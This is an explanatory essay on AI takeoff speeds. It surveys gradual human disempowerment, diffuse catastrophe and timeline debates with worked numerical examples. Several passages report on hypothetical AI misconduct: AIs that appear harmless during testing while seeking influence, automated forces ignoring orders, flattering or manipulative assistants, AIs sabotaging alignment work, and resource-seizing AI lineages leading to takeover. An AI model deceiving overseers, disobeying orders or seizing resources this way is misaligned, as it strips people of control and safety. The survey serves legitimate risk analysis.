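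*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, objects that this doesn't explain why people as a whole would lose out. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever is left. The likely result is extreme inequality among people rather than a loss for everyone. For everyone to lose, AIs would need to own property, or to spend people's money in ways that don't serve them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors expected present arrangements to start breaking down over AI rights.

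Only people have ever made and passed on cultural ideas, so ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. If AIs could do a movement's preaching and farming, the movement could thrive however badly its human members did. The critique accepts this point but argues that people would still choose what to watch and read, and would probably copy those who are visibly flourishing and avoid what has harmed others. Both replies are much stronger if people still have money.

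States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In 1918, at the end of a war that had relied on mass armies and women's work, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. A government with AI officials and weapons would have less reason to fear strikes or soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might also ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They would still formally be in charge, but no person could follow the legal system.

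### When a government stops living on wages

The figures below are for an imaginary country in which output triples while AI replaces most workers. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20% throughout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

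The change begins when companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do. Government revenue more than doubles, so the finance ministry faces no crisis.

But the government now has different reasons to spend. Before the change, 5 spent on schools might have raised wages by 20 and brought back 6 in tax. Afterwards, the same schooling raises wages by only 5 and brings back 1.5, whereas 5 spent on power stations for data centers might raise profits by 40 and bring back 8. The government can easily afford the schools, but it no longer gains financially from them. Elections every few years make the quicker return more tempting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policy as one way that gradual disempowerment happens.

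Next, political power shifts away from workers. A general strike would once have stopped nearly all revenue, because profits also depended on workers, but now it threatens about a seventh of revenue. The companies that pay most of the tax can threaten to move abroad, and can spend their growing profits on lobbying and influencing what voters see. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give the state unprecedented influence over what citizens think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

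People can lose influence without anyone wanting to harm them, and attempts to defend them in one area run into losses in the others. Laws could protect people's incomes, for instance, but the companies that gain from replacing workers also help to shape the laws. A proposal to tax AI profits and share the money therefore meets richer opponents and weaker supporters each year. Without such protection, workers lose more ground, and the next year's government budget depends even less on taxing their wages.

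Voters could stop this process. In the example, doubling the tax on profits would raise another 54, nearly twice what workers have lost in wages. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations called "A-corps" for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that they can tax AI and redistribute the money. It also suggests that taxes might distort AIs' behavior less than people's, since AIs may have no real sense of leisure and so no reason to work less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a pathway from AI replacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities, but the last step happens only if redistribution fails.

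Oil states offer some evidence on whether governments would stop serving citizens they no longer depended on. Rulers who get their revenue from oil don't need much from taxpayers, and many have given their citizens little say. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one and saved much of the money for its citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly expects cheap AI labor to remove a major force that pushes countries to work for their citizens, though established democracies might last for at least a while. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians for almost everything except oil revenue.

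### Why a slow takeoff favors this outcome

The process takes time. If the share of revenue that comes from wages in the country in the table falls by three percentage points a year, it will take about 18 years to drop from 69% to 14%. At ten points a year, it will take between five and six years. A takeoff of a few weeks would end before most companies had reorganized.

Gradual disempowerment also requires many competing adopters, since companies and governments hand over work largely because they fear losing to others that do. There must also be no sudden event. Opponents of a coup know what to resist and when, but automating one more benefits office looks like a local decision with obvious advantages, especially to people used to many similar ones.

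*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the strongest case for the view it criticizes by describing a scenario with about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they flatter their users and sometimes spend resources on pointless aims of their own. People who rely on them still gain an advantage over people who don't. Users come to think the waste is fine, and many prefer AIs that play the problem down. People who object use less AI and fall behind, so the share of resources that serves any human purpose keeps shrinking.

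A long takeoff also makes this scenario less stable. The AIs have to stay slightly misaligned for years, while millions of them work on alignment at perhaps a hundred times human speed. They may fix the misalignment if they are aligned enough to help, and if they sabotage the work, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. The scenario requires AIs that do neither, which could last if customers kept preferring the flattering AIs and developers had little reason to sell anything else.

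### The aristocracy that lost its power

Groups have lost power before without obviously suffering for it. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. The economy grew so much that individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, and other people mostly gained. Barnett thought AIs with their own goals could likewise gain power while trading peacefully with people, to the benefit of both.

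Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. He noted that retirees already live on savings, investments and government welfare, and that the law protects them even though the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AIs, since chimpanzees could hardly have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. He also expected AIs to manage capital better than people and eventually own all of it.

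Compound growth shows how both could be partly right. If people own 99% of capital and earn 5% a year, while AIs own 1% and earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything, the AIs own half after 99 years. By then people's capital has grown more than a hundredfold. People could also let AIs invest for them, which would narrow the gap in returns. But people have living expenses, and if they spend all of their 5% each year, their wealth never grows. Even great wealth helps only while courts enforce ownership and the price of necessities doesn't rise faster than that wealth.

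David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, questioned the historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Whether they lost wealth depends on the period. Many British landowners did well out of rents and coal for much of the nineteenth century, then lost heavily after the 1870s, when cheap imported grain drove rents down. In either period, aristocrats could also take jobs or marry into industrial families, and people facing more capable AI may have no equivalent.

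Barnett also claims in the comment that AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right, so a flourishing AI civilization could be worth having even if people had less power in it. People who accept this would consider some forms of disempowerment harmless or even good, however long the takeoff lasted, and better forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement with people who reject it.

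### Would obedient AIs warn their users?

A person with an aligned assistant could ask it where things are heading and, if the answer was bad, what to do about it. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could make each AI do what its designers intend at little extra cost. The commenter worried more about people using AI to grab power.

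One commenter argued that an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years but also not want their beliefs questioned today. An AI that respects the second wish is doing as it is told, and its user may still end up miserable or dead. An AI could instead steer people toward wiser choices, but then they would have less control over it, and people who aren't yet wise would have to decide to build it that way. Another commenter thought the damage would be limited. If only 1% of people took good advice, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but this would be a one-time loss, and the people who listened could help the others.

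Good advice may also fail because no user can act on it alone. Suppose each of a hundred companies can gain 3 by replacing its staff, but doing so causes harm of 5, spread evenly across all hundred. An honest assistant would tell each company that it would gain by replacing its staff, but that they would all be worse off if they all did so. If they all go ahead, each gains 3 and suffers 5, for a net loss of 2. To avoid this, they would need a law or an agreement, which their assistants might help them negotiate and check.

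*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that leaders could reach such agreements fairly easily. A few countries and companies would lead in AI, and the dozens of people running them could consult truthful advisers and would deal with one another repeatedly. It is hard to see how all of them would lose power if alignment were solved. The critique therefore estimates that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

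If the critique is right, most people still lose their influence, and their welfare depends on the goodwill of a few dozen others. A participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that there is about a 40% chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and about a 10% chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI after accounting for safeguards. The 40% combines outcomes that the critique treats as separate.

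### A public that can see what is happening

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the ways societies respond to changes they dislike. The feedback in their scenario always makes things worse, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to interpret what AI is doing to them, organize for and against it, and sometimes reverse its course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

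Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's reaction to the expected arrival of advanced AI, which he calls a "social singularity". His criticism gives us reason to think a quiet loss of human influence is less likely, but a slow takeoff full of social conflict would have its own dangers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests leaving most work on the problem for later, because people will understand it better once it begins and could use powerful AI to respond. If everyone is losing power, everyone also has a strong reason to stop it. Preparing for a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is more urgent because people would not get a second chance to respond.

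If people wait, they may understand the problem best when they can do least about it. In the imaginary country, a general strike goes from a serious threat at the start to a minor one by the end. A majority that forms in the fifteenth year may be unable to win what a smaller movement could have won in the fifth. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that human control of armed forces may erode too subtly for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority.

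### Measuring a loss of influence

Earlier action would require a way to measure how much influence people have already lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, AI's share of economic output separately from labor and capital. Ordinary statistics count the profits of an AI-run company as capital income, even if no person makes any of its decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* lists related open problems, such as distinguishing AI that assists people from AI that displaces them, and finding the point beyond which human influence is badly compromised. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

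*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the problem became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly. That last finding fits the worry that people will choose AIs that weaken them. These are effects on individual users, though, and a whole population losing influence would be a much larger change. The study suggests one possible route, in which teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone, and what the teams produce drifts away from human values.

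*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal model of one person with an AI adviser. It defines disempowerment at time *t* as

*D*ₜ = *V*(alone) − E[*V*ₜ]

where *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved with no adviser, and E[*V*ₜ] is the expected value of how things actually go from time *t*. The model judges both by the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 100 alone and can now expect 70, *D* is 30. With a benevolent adviser the same person might expect 120, which makes *D* negative. Yet the model also shows that, under certain assumptions, what people can secure without relying on the adviser's messages shrinks as its influence grows. The person who expects 120 might be able to guarantee only 40 if the adviser turned bad. Measures of how well people are doing would miss that loss entirely.

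*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI isn't enough by itself. But people could meet that definition even if they kept formal authority. A British monarch, for example, can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. People may not know whether they still have real authority over AI until they try to use it.

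### A different kind of risk, or more of it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual progress in AI is dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that a slow takeoff is worse than a fast one. A fast takeoff leaves little time for gradual disempowerment, but it can end with a misaligned AI taking all human influence at once. Even if a fast takeoff goes well, AI will still do nearly everything better than people, so companies and governments won't need them, and people will depend on the goodwill of the AI or of whoever controls it. A single aligned system might protect people better than many competitors would, since no rival could force it to cut them out, but a single ruler with an obedient AI might not protect them at all.

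A slow takeoff could make disempowerment without a takeover more likely and still be less dangerous overall. To use made-up numbers, someone might put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at 30% in a fast takeoff, and think that if it doesn't happen, there is a 30% chance that people lose their influence later anyway. Disempowerment without a takeover then has a 21% chance, and the total risk is 51%. For a slow takeoff, the same person might lower the chance of a sudden takeover to 10% and raise the chance of later disempowerment to 40%. Disempowerment without a takeover then has a 36% chance, but the total risk falls to 46%. The slow takeoff would be more dangerous than the fast one only if the chance of later disempowerment, given no sudden takeover, were above about 46% instead of 40%.

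That calculation treats takeover and gradual disempowerment as separate, but they may not be. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors said that gradual disempowerment was interesting in good part because it makes takeover more likely, much as races do. An AI would find it easier to overthrow people who had already put it in charge of their armies and power stations. If this doubles the risk of takeover in the slow case to 20%, the total becomes 52%, slightly more than in the fast case.

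Gradual disempowerment may also be less bad than a takeover. People who keep their wealth and some chance of regaining power have lost less than people whom an AI has killed. If gradual disempowerment counts as half as bad as a takeover, the fast case scores about 41 and the slow case 36, even with the doubled risk of takeover. The slow case would look worse again if most gradual losses were permanent and eventually left people unable to feed themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

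## The argument from diffuse catastrophe: disaster with no single cause

People can lose control gradually without any AI seizing power. They could also face a diffuse catastrophe, which no single AI or decision causes. It results from many interacting failures, each of which people could have handled on its own. This usually requires companies and governments to be using AI widely, so it fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one.

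Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilization or permanently cripple it. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence escapes control. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have ruined public debate, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments dealing with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

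The danger can rise even if shocks get no worse. Suppose a large shock comes once every ten years on average. If the chance that a shock causes collapse rises from 1% to 30%, the yearly risk of collapse rises from 0.1% to 3%.

The weakest step in the argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Interconnection explains why a failure might spread everywhere, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

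Kasirzadeh's argument does not favor a fast takeoff. Damage needs time to accumulate, but she doesn't say how long this generally takes, and in her scenario speed is part of the problem, because companies adopt AI too quickly for workers to adjust. She proposes that regulators in each sector watch for dangerous combinations, as financial regulators do, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI.

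### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a disaster in two stages. In the first, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly. For example, a political campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones win votes, but it can't test in the same way whether its candidate would create the society voters want.

Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first the AI plans better patrols, so both crime and complaints fall. Once it has made the simple improvements, the easiest way to reduce complaints further may be to discourage people from complaining. The public notices, and the police start measuring how safe people feel instead. The AI then finds ways to make people feel safe when they aren't.

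Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses, until the system becomes too complex for them to correct by their own reasoning. They would then need AI to help correct it, and they would have to judge that AI's work by something they can measure too.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while, and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that holds back falls behind its rivals.

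In the second stage, some AIs seek influence. Training favors systems that score well, which gives these AIs a reason to do so. Testing for good behavior may therefore reward AIs that are good at appearing harmless. They stay useful until so much depends on automation that people couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or natural disaster then sets off a few failures, which strain other systems and cause more. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order.

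The first stage requires correction to fail almost everywhere. But people can often tell that they are ill or have been robbed, whatever the official figures show, and political opponents gain by exposing false figures. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this stage is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim its objections are decisive. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce the influence-seeking AIs of the second stage. Developers might get systems that roughly do what people want before those systems are sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

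Christiano assumes that people use AI widely, which he thinks becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. But he writes that the problems are worse when progress is fast, and that he is scared even if people have several years. In a very fast takeoff, he expects much the same problems inside one AI laboratory. His account is a reason to solve alignment, but not a reason to prefer a fast takeoff.

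### Companies that nobody controls

In Christiano's first stage, people use AI to pursue badly chosen goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) puts more weight on competition. In Critch's scenario, companies adopt AI that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Critch calls this network the "production web".

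The companies supply people with cheap goods, so people find it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed them. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

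Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to stay away. Critch therefore thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough, and he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies.

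In a review of the post, one reader objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Another objection is that an aligned company could be just as automated, trade in the same network and still use its profits for its shareholders. In Critch's story, training produces the companies' real objectives, which are opaque and which nobody chose, so misalignment causes much of the harm. Competition could still harm people if each aligned company served its own shareholders and polluted shared resources, but governments would then face a more familiar problem.

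Critch says the danger exists in both slow and fast takeoffs. In his fast version, a company releases free bargaining software on the first day, and developers use it to build automated trading organizations. By day 150 these organizations have deals with almost every major company. Early in the second year, some of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. He thinks a slow war would give people more chances to make peace, but it could still kill everyone if both sides kept reluctantly building deadlier robots.

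A commenter on Critch's post thought a slower takeoff would reduce the risk of this kind of failure, but much less than it would reduce the risk from a single AI. If so, diffuse catastrophe could be the main danger of a slow takeoff even if a slow takeoff is safer overall. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of ending in a takeover by one AI and a 10% chance of ending in a diffuse catastrophe, while a slow takeoff has a 5% chance of the first and an 8% chance of the second. Moving from a fast takeoff to a slow one then raises diffuse catastrophe's share of the total risk from a quarter to over 60%, while the total falls from 40% to 13%.

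### A crowded few years

Speed matters more directly in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. He assumes that superintelligence arrives between six months and three years after transformative AI, which changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. At that pace, people still make important decisions, but under intense pressure.

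Developers in his scenario can align transformative AI well enough to make it enormously useful, but they don't know how to align superintelligence reliably. At least three of them are within six months of one another. Several dangers grow at the same time:

- war between countries
- misuse of AI, for example to create a pandemic
- a company that becomes powerful enough to seize control
- a country that does the same
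- an AI that escapes human control

Everyone's behavior makes sense given their incentives and how little they know. Companies race because other companies are racing, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Hobbhahn compares the atmosphere to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. Eventually at least one of the dangers causes an irreversible catastrophe.

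If each of the five independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the total risk is about 41%. Eliminating one of them lowers it only to 34%. Hobbhahn similarly finds his own scenario unsatisfying because people can't tell from it which problem to work on. He calls it his median scenario for catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, and thinks AI development could plausibly go very well.

The scenario depends on nobody slowing AI development down. Hobbhahn considers it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause or merge with another. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is some evidence against this, although a temporary pause by one company wouldn't end a race. One commenter thought there might be clever ways to change incentives or improve coordination. These would be especially valuable because they could reduce several of the dangers at once.

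Another commenter said that Hobbhahn had implicitly assumed there would be no warning shot, a serious AI failure short of catastrophe that could prompt stronger precautions. In a takeoff this slow, the commenter expected misaligned AI to kill a significant number of people before superintelligence arrived, and thought those deaths would greatly change the situation. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits by then, so people would have no reason to pause. The commenter still believed that dozens of deaths in a single incident would be enough to raise the alarm. The response would then be a political question. French voters, for example, have judged nuclear power to be worth the risk of accidents, while German and Italian voters have not.

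Hobbhahn may be right that people would reason this way, but the reasoning is poor. Suppose AI saves 100,000 lives a year through better medicine and kills 500 people in accidents. That is a good reason to keep using it, but little evidence about whether the next, more capable system will be safe. Developers could pause training of the next system and still save those lives by continuing to use the present one. Hobbhahn makes part of this point himself when he says that the early systems do more good than harm and that critics are worried about their successors.

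His scenario isn't an argument for a fast takeoff. A quicker transition would leave less time for human mistakes, but superintelligence would arrive before developers knew how to align it. A longer one could relieve some of the pressure and give them time to learn how.

### When the takeoff goes well

Raemon grants optimists much more in *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. He supposes that superintelligent AIs are moderately likely to be somewhat nice, that experiments on weaker systems teach developers useful lessons, and that defenses stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. But he also supposes that nobody can arrange a global halt, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

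Even then, he guesses that most biological humans will be gone within about 10 to 80 years. AIs might kill them, or they might die out. Some might upload their minds to computers, not always voluntarily, or change themselves so much that they stop being human in any ordinary sense.

The argument, which draws partly on Hanson's ideas, assumes that people and AIs can easily copy and modify digital minds, and that at least one line of AIs wants to seize as many resources as it can. It also assumes that no central authority exists to stop that line, and that the solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources. AIs that seize more can make more copies of themselves, and the copies inherit the same tendency. The AIs that remain are then the ones best at competing, whatever the first generation was like.

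Machines could go through this process much faster than living things. Suppose one AI in a million is inclined to seize resources, and its descendants multiply 10% faster than other AIs each generation. They would make up half of all AIs after about 145 generations. That would take about 3,600 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than three years if AIs produced a new generation every week.

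Raemon doesn't expect ordinary human decency to protect people from much more powerful neighbors. States run by humans have repeatedly conquered weaker peoples and taken their land. He also thinks whatever replaced people might not be conscious. Competition would preserve the ability to plan, but an AI might be able to plan without feeling anything.

He says he is very uncertain and isn't claiming that everyone obviously dies. In a footnote he calls all the starting assumptions, and the figure of 80 years, very unrealistic. He examines them because many people seem to expect a future of this kind. The range of 10 to 80 years is therefore what he thinks would follow if those people were right, not his own forecast.

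### Could the AIs prevent it?

Superintelligent AIs should be able to see where the competition is heading and agree to stop it. Raemon thinks they probably could, and he would count that as a solution. But they have to do it while AIs that care about anything besides winning are still strong enough to enforce an agreement. In the example above, the resource-seizing AIs grow from about 2% of the total after two years to about 74% after three. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on AIs being intelligent enough to run the solar system but slow to deal with an obvious threat to their own values.

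Such an agreement might not need a single ruler. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, suggests that people centralize some power in the state largely because they have lacked other reliable ways to manage shared problems. Plentiful AI, with the right institutions, might provide such ways.

A growing supply of resources could also keep the peace, since AIs could expand without taking anything from people. Raemon accepts that this might work for years or decades. How long it lasts depends on how fast energy use grows. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, or about 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, AIs would be using all of the sun's output after 44 years. Doubling every three months would shorten that to 11 years, while growth of 3% a year would extend it to about a thousand. Slower growth would therefore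 give people much longer to agree on protections.

Raemon argues that defenses on Earth are unlikely to hold forever against someone who has taken the resources of whole galaxies. A commenter pointed out that this depends on the technology. If people could defend one region of space perfectly, they would lose the rest of the universe to the competition but wouldn't die out.

The most contested part of the argument is the remedy. Raemon thinks a good future needs a permanent safeguard, powerful enough to stop destructive competition everywhere and wise enough to let other kinds of change continue. He admits that this sounds almost godlike, and that many attempts to build it could cause stagnation. One commenter prefers to "muddle through", and compares planning now to planning in 1712 after seeing an early steam engine. Someone then couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, and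 any detailed plan they made for a permanently good future would have failed or made things worse. The commenter also fears who would hold such power if people started centralizing it now, since nobody could escape a bad ruler.

Raemon replied that he was rejecting muddling through only if it was done without perfect safeguards, and that he had no plan for reaching those safeguards without some muddling. He also considered sending uploaded human minds to every star before the worst competitors could get there, but that didn't satisfy him either, because it could lead to war and some of the uploads would probably do horrible things to other digital minds.

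Of all these accounts, Raemon's comes closest to supporting a fast takeoff, because a single winner could be the central authority that his scenario lacks. But that winner would have to be aligned far more thoroughly than the AIs he imagines, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to achieve this. He concludes instead that people need to solve the hard parts of alignment early in the takeoff, even if everything else goes well. Another commenter doubted that speed mattered much in the long run, and expected people to end up no longer deciding their own future whether takeoff lasted five months, five years or twenty years.

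## Earlier arrival and a shorter time to prepare

Most of the dangers described so far begin before superintelligence, once weaker AI is powerful enough to change the world. Christiano remarked in 2018 that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact sooner. If he is right, a slow takeoff may leave less time to prepare before the first serious dangers arrive, even though some people hope it will give them more.

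Christiano expects that, probably years before anyone builds AI that could make the economy grow 100% a year, there will be AI that could make it grow perhaps 50% a year. Weaker systems would therefore be transforming the world for years before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous when he discussed the essay with Christiano in 2021. He accepted that slow takeoff means an earlier impact relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today, than he does. People also disagree about when superintelligence becomes reachable, because the date depends on how they believe intelligence scales. On the graph he thinks is correct, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

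### Which date to hold fixed

Both men can be right because they hold different dates fixed. The table counts from 2026 and uses made-up dates for transformative AI and superintelligence.

| Held fixed | Takeoff | Transformative AI | Superintelligence | Years before takeoff | Years during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in 2040 | Slow | 2032 | 2040 | 6 | 8 |
| | Fast | 2039 | 2040 | 13 | 1 |
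| Transformative AI in 2032 | Slow | 2032 | 2040 | 6 | 8 |
| | Fast | 2032 | 2033 | 6 | 1 |
| Neither | Slow | 2029 | 2035 | 3 | 6 |
| | Fast | 2039 | 2040 | 13 | 1 |

Christiano compares slow and fast takeoffs that reach superintelligence at the same date. If that date is 2040, people have six years to prepare for transformative AI in a slow takeoff and thirteen in a fast one. Yudkowsky's graph is close to a comparison in which transformative AI arrives at the same date instead. If that date is 2032, people have six years to prepare for it either way, and then another eight years before superintelligence in a slow takeoff or one in a fast takeoff.

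In the first comparison, a slow takeoff has seven fewer years before takeoff and seven more during it. In the second, it adds seven years without removing any. So a slow takeoff is worse in these two comparisons only if a year before transformative AI is worth more than a year after it. That depends partly on which danger people are preparing for. People have fourteen years to prepare for a superintelligent AI that seizes power in 2040, however those years are divided. But if the danger is that ordinary criminals get hold of transformative AI, the deadline is 2032 in a slow takeoff and 2039 in a fast one.

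The slow takeoff does worse in the last pair of rows, where useful early systems help build their successors, so superintelligence also arrives five years sooner. Compared with a fast takeoff, a slow one then leaves ten fewer years to prepare before it begins and only five more while it is under way, so the total time to prepare falls from fourteen years to nine. Whether this happens depends on how much early AI speeds up later AI.

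The word "slow" makes this harder to discuss. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains that it has led people to waste a lot of time arguing past each other, and offers to bet that the confusion will have real-world consequences. A reply suggests describing separately whether a takeoff is rapid or gradual and whether it starts soon or late. The slow takeoff in the first comparison is then gradual and starts soon, while the fast one is rapid and starts late. Another commenter defends the old words by comparing a drive from Los Angeles to New York that starts on Monday with a flight on Friday, which is faster even though it arrives later.

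Using different terms doesn't settle when takeoff begins. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have a less powerful kind of AI in mind than others do. They therefore date the start of takeoff earlier and see the same sequence of events as a longer takeoff.

### How money brings later systems forward

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation, describes how better AI can lead to still better AI. AI that automates more tasks has more economic impact, which attracts investment in the next system. Such AI can also speed up hardware design, making computing power cheaper. The presentation measures progress by "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.

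Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times today's effective compute. Chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. If spending stays flat, effective compute grows about 2.8-fold a year and reaches the target in 6.6 years. If early products earn enough for developers to double their spending every year, effective compute grows about 5.7-fold a year and reaches the target in four years. Selling the early systems would then bring superintelligence forward by more than two and a half years.

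Christiano expected a lot of money to flow in this way. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and guessed that this spending would reach trillions before the end of takeoff. He expected companies to spend much of this in the hope of future profits. He thought technology firms could fairly easily raise AI revenue to a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting research they already paid for.

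Yudkowsky doubted that AI would earn so much so early, because he thought regulators would keep many useful products off the market. He expected large early profits mainly in lightly regulated fields, and cited Bitcoin as a technology that grew before governments could stop it. If he was right, there would be less money to develop later systems sooner, but society would also have fewer years of being transformed by AI before any catastrophe.

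AI revenue growth has so far been closer to what Christiano expected. A 2023 estimate put that year's revenue from large general AI models at about $1 billion, with $10 billion possible within two or three years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue alone was running at more than $20 billion a year.

The 2023 estimate came with a way of using revenue as evidence. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's yearly revenue just before it could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion is two steps up, so in a third of their scenarios takeoff would already have happened. If people who expect a slow takeoff predicted all along that revenue would get this high, the odds shift toward a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2, and someone who gave it a 50% chance should now give it 60%. At $20 billion, revenue has passed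 a little over half the range, and the same person should be at about 69%.

That shift is modest, and it relies on an invented range. Yudkowsky also allowed that somebody might sell a superhuman translator for six months and make a lot of money, but he thought everyone would still die afterward. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, perhaps a strange offshoot of the products on sale at the time. Money spent on those products might do little to make the prototype arrive sooner.

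### How AI-assisted research brings them forward

AI can also do some of the research itself. Astral Codex Ten imagines a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, then systems that do 2%, 5% and 50%, and finally an AGI that does all of it. If the AI's share takes no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, an AI that does 1% of the work makes research only 1% faster. One that does half makes it twice as fast, and one that does 90% makes it ten times as fast.

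Suppose superintelligence is fourteen years of human work away. AI can do 10% of the first four years' work, 30% of the next four, half of the next four and 90% of the last two. Developers who use it throughout finish in 8.6 years. If they wait to use it until it can do 90% of the work, they need twelve years for the first three stages and about ten weeks for the last, or 12.2 years. Early use therefore shortens the time to prepare by 3.6 years.

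A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* made the same point about existing programming tools. If people waited to use any AI tools until they could build a full superintelligence, they would have more time overall, but the ending would be more abrupt. In the commenter's example, developers who use AI throughout see research go from slightly faster than normal to twice as fast, then ten times as fast, while those who hold back see it jump from normal speed to ten times as fast.

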